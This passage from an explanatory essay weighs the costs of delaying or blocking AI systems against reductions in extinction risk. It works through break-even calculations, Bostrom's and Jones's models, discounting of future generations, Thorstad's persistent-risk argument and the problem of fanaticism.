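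The delays are short partly because the model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. The real death rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. It will rise over decades as the people alive today grow older. At a death rate of 1%, the same formula extends the eight-month wait in the table to between eight and nine years.

The actual number of deaths also gives a break-even point. Suppose a cure would prevent 57 million deaths a year. About 0.7% of the world's population would then die because of a one-year delay, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as it loses. The value of a statistical life doesn't matter, because both the losses and the gains are counted in lives. This break-even point is more than a hundred times the 0.006 percentage points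 at which a block that costs only money breaks even.

It also assumes that people who die during the delay lose as much as people who would die in an extinction. This is reasonable if the cure would make the old young again. But if the cure gave them only ten more years, and extinction took 40 from the average person, the break-even would fall below 0.2 points. The loss from delay would be smaller still if specialised medical AI, which the draft treaty would allow, could find some of the cures.

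In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide release, because researchers can probably learn the most about a system's safety once it exists. A leading developer could pause only until a competitor caught up. This is a possible reason to stop competitors from catching up, provided the leader would actually spend the extra time on safety.

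Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less regulated places. The analysis covers only the interests of people alive now, and even they would disagree about timing, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than healthy people with comfortable lives.

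### If the first system already exists

All these calculations compare having AI with not having it. When the first system is already in use, blocking later ones costs only the benefit that they would have added. Suppose that later systems account for 10% of the total benefit:

| What blocking costs | Break-even for blocking all AI | Break-even for blocking later systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output for all AI | 0.006 points | 0.0006 points |
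| A year's delay to a cure | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |

In money, blocking the later systems costs $120 billion instead of $1.2 trillion. In lives, it costs 5.7 million instead of 57 million.

Blocking later systems may also achieve much less, because the first system may already carry most of the risk. Let R be the extinction risk from all AI systems together, s the share that blocking the later ones would remove, and b their share of the benefit. If B is the break-even for blocking all AI, then blocking the later systems is worthwhile when:

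sR > bB, or R > (b/s) × B

If later systems bring 10% of the benefit and 10% of the risk, the two shares cancel, so the total risk must be as high to justify blocking only those systems as to justify blocking all AI. Blocking only the later systems is easier to justify when their share of the risk is larger than their share of the benefit. The next table keeps their share of the benefit at 10%.

| Later systems' share of the risk | Total AI risk needed if blocking costs money | Total AI risk needed if it delays a cure |
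|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.006% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 7% |

A later system could easily add more than its share of the risk if its developer is careless or its weights are public, but it may add much less if it has the same flaws as the first system.

These figures also assume that the block removes the later systems' risk for good. If it only postpones those systems by a year, the gain is the reduction in risk that safety work achieves in that year. If a later system has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a year's work cuts this by a tenth, the gain is 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to justify a delay that needs a gain of 0.07 points. If the chance were 0.5%, the gain would be 0.05 points, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

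Later systems look even less valuable in Jones's growth model. Suppose the first system has already raised growth from 2% to 9.2%, and later ones would raise it to 10%. They would add a tenth of the extra growth, but with γ at 2, the highest risk worth accepting for them is 0.17%, compared with 4.9% for AI as a whole. This limit falls by much more than a factor of ten because the last increase in wealth is worth the least. If the first system has also achieved nine tenths of the fall in the death rate, the limit is 3.4% for later systems, compared with 29% for AI as a whole. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) similarly extends the model to include growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting AI's risk.

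The 10% share is plausible only if the public can use the first system. If its owner keeps it inside the company, the next system might supply most of the public benefit, and the break-evens for blocking that next system would be close to those for blocking all AI.

### Future generations and discounting

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. For the 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. Other philosophers think the absence of billions of good lives would be a loss even though nobody would be there to suffer it.

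Jones shows how much even modest concern for future people can matter. One version of the spending model adds a single future generation as large as the present one. Its members count for twice as much as people alive now, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the loss from extinction. The break-evens for blocking all AI fall to about 0.002 and 0.23 points, and those for blocking later systems to 0.0002 and 0.023. A short delay wouldn't deprive the future generation of its cure, which would exist by the time its members needed it.

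If thousands of future generations count, the deaths during a delay are a small part of the total. The main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity before a safe superintelligence could prevent it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares AI risk with this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safe AI would end it, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when only people alive now count. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could still be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept a larger one.

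Shulman and Thornley advise against building government policy on the value of future lives. Taking that value seriously could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would reject. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety with public support. That argument is more plausible for cheap measures like detecting pathogens than for a long halt, which could impose large losses on people now alive.

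Discounting can make future generations count for almost nothing. American agencies have used yearly rates from 2% to 7%. At 7%, saving a life in a hundred years is worth about 1/870 as much as saving one today, and at 2%, about a seventh. Discounting future money makes sense because people can invest money and have more later, but it is harder to explain why a death should matter less because it happens later.

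But a lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because many more future people would live longer. Part of this increase comes from assuming that the population keeps growing faster when people live longer. In a simpler example with constant births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

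### When the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity faces a high risk of extinction should often put less value on reducing it now. The simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r)/r

If extinction risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

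Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't change later risks. The probability of survival rises by fr. Surviving gives humanity this century and an uncertain future, worth v/r in total, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The cut is larger in percentage points when the risk is high, but the expected future is worth proportionally less. Sotos's example of the 3,000 biologists works in a similar way.

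The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth if the risk later falls permanently to a lower level. The table gives this value in centuries of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

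Safety work today therefore has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts both. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk by that much. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as some have on reducing pollution. Thorstad replies that new technology is the main source of danger and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

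A blog post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, offers two good replies. One is that superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once. If people get through its arrival safely, or if nobody can build it, the risk doesn't return every century. The other is that nobody knows the long-run risk. The post gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will make humanity permanently safe. With a 5% chance of the best case in Thorstad's table, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth at least eight centuries, even if the cut is worth almost nothing in all other cases.

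Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. That period may be short if the first safe system can prevent later ones from causing a catastrophe. But if every new system brings its own risk, the danger continues, and blocking this year's system is worth less unless people also deal with next year's. Thorstad's argument therefore favours lasting rules over blocking one system at a time.

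The argument has little effect on calculations that count only people alive now. Even a risk of 20% per century reduces the expected remaining life of someone with 40 years left by only about 4%, so Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on safety would be almost unchanged.

### Very small probabilities

If the future could be large enough, even a minute reduction in extinction risk seems to outweigh everything else. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives 10⁵² as a possible number of future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth a trillion lives. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances decide what to do, and many consider it a sign of a mistake in the reasoning. Defenders of safety work can answer that their case can rest on a 5% or 10% chance of lasting safety, which is not tiny.

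A further AI system might cause extinction, but it might also help prevent it, for instance by detecting a dangerous pathogen. Placing a huge value on the future makes both possibilities matter more, so it doesn't settle whether to block the system. If the future matters 10⁴⁰ times as much as anything else, the decision depends on whether blocking raises or lowers the total risk of extinction.

The same problem affects the smallest break-even reductions in risk here. No forecaster can distinguish an extinction risk of 1% from one of 1.0006%, so a block that needs to lower the risk by only 0.0006 percentage points will seem worthwhile to almost anyone who thinks it helps at all. But a block that moved research to less careful developers could raise the risk by more than that, and it would do harm even if it cost nothing.
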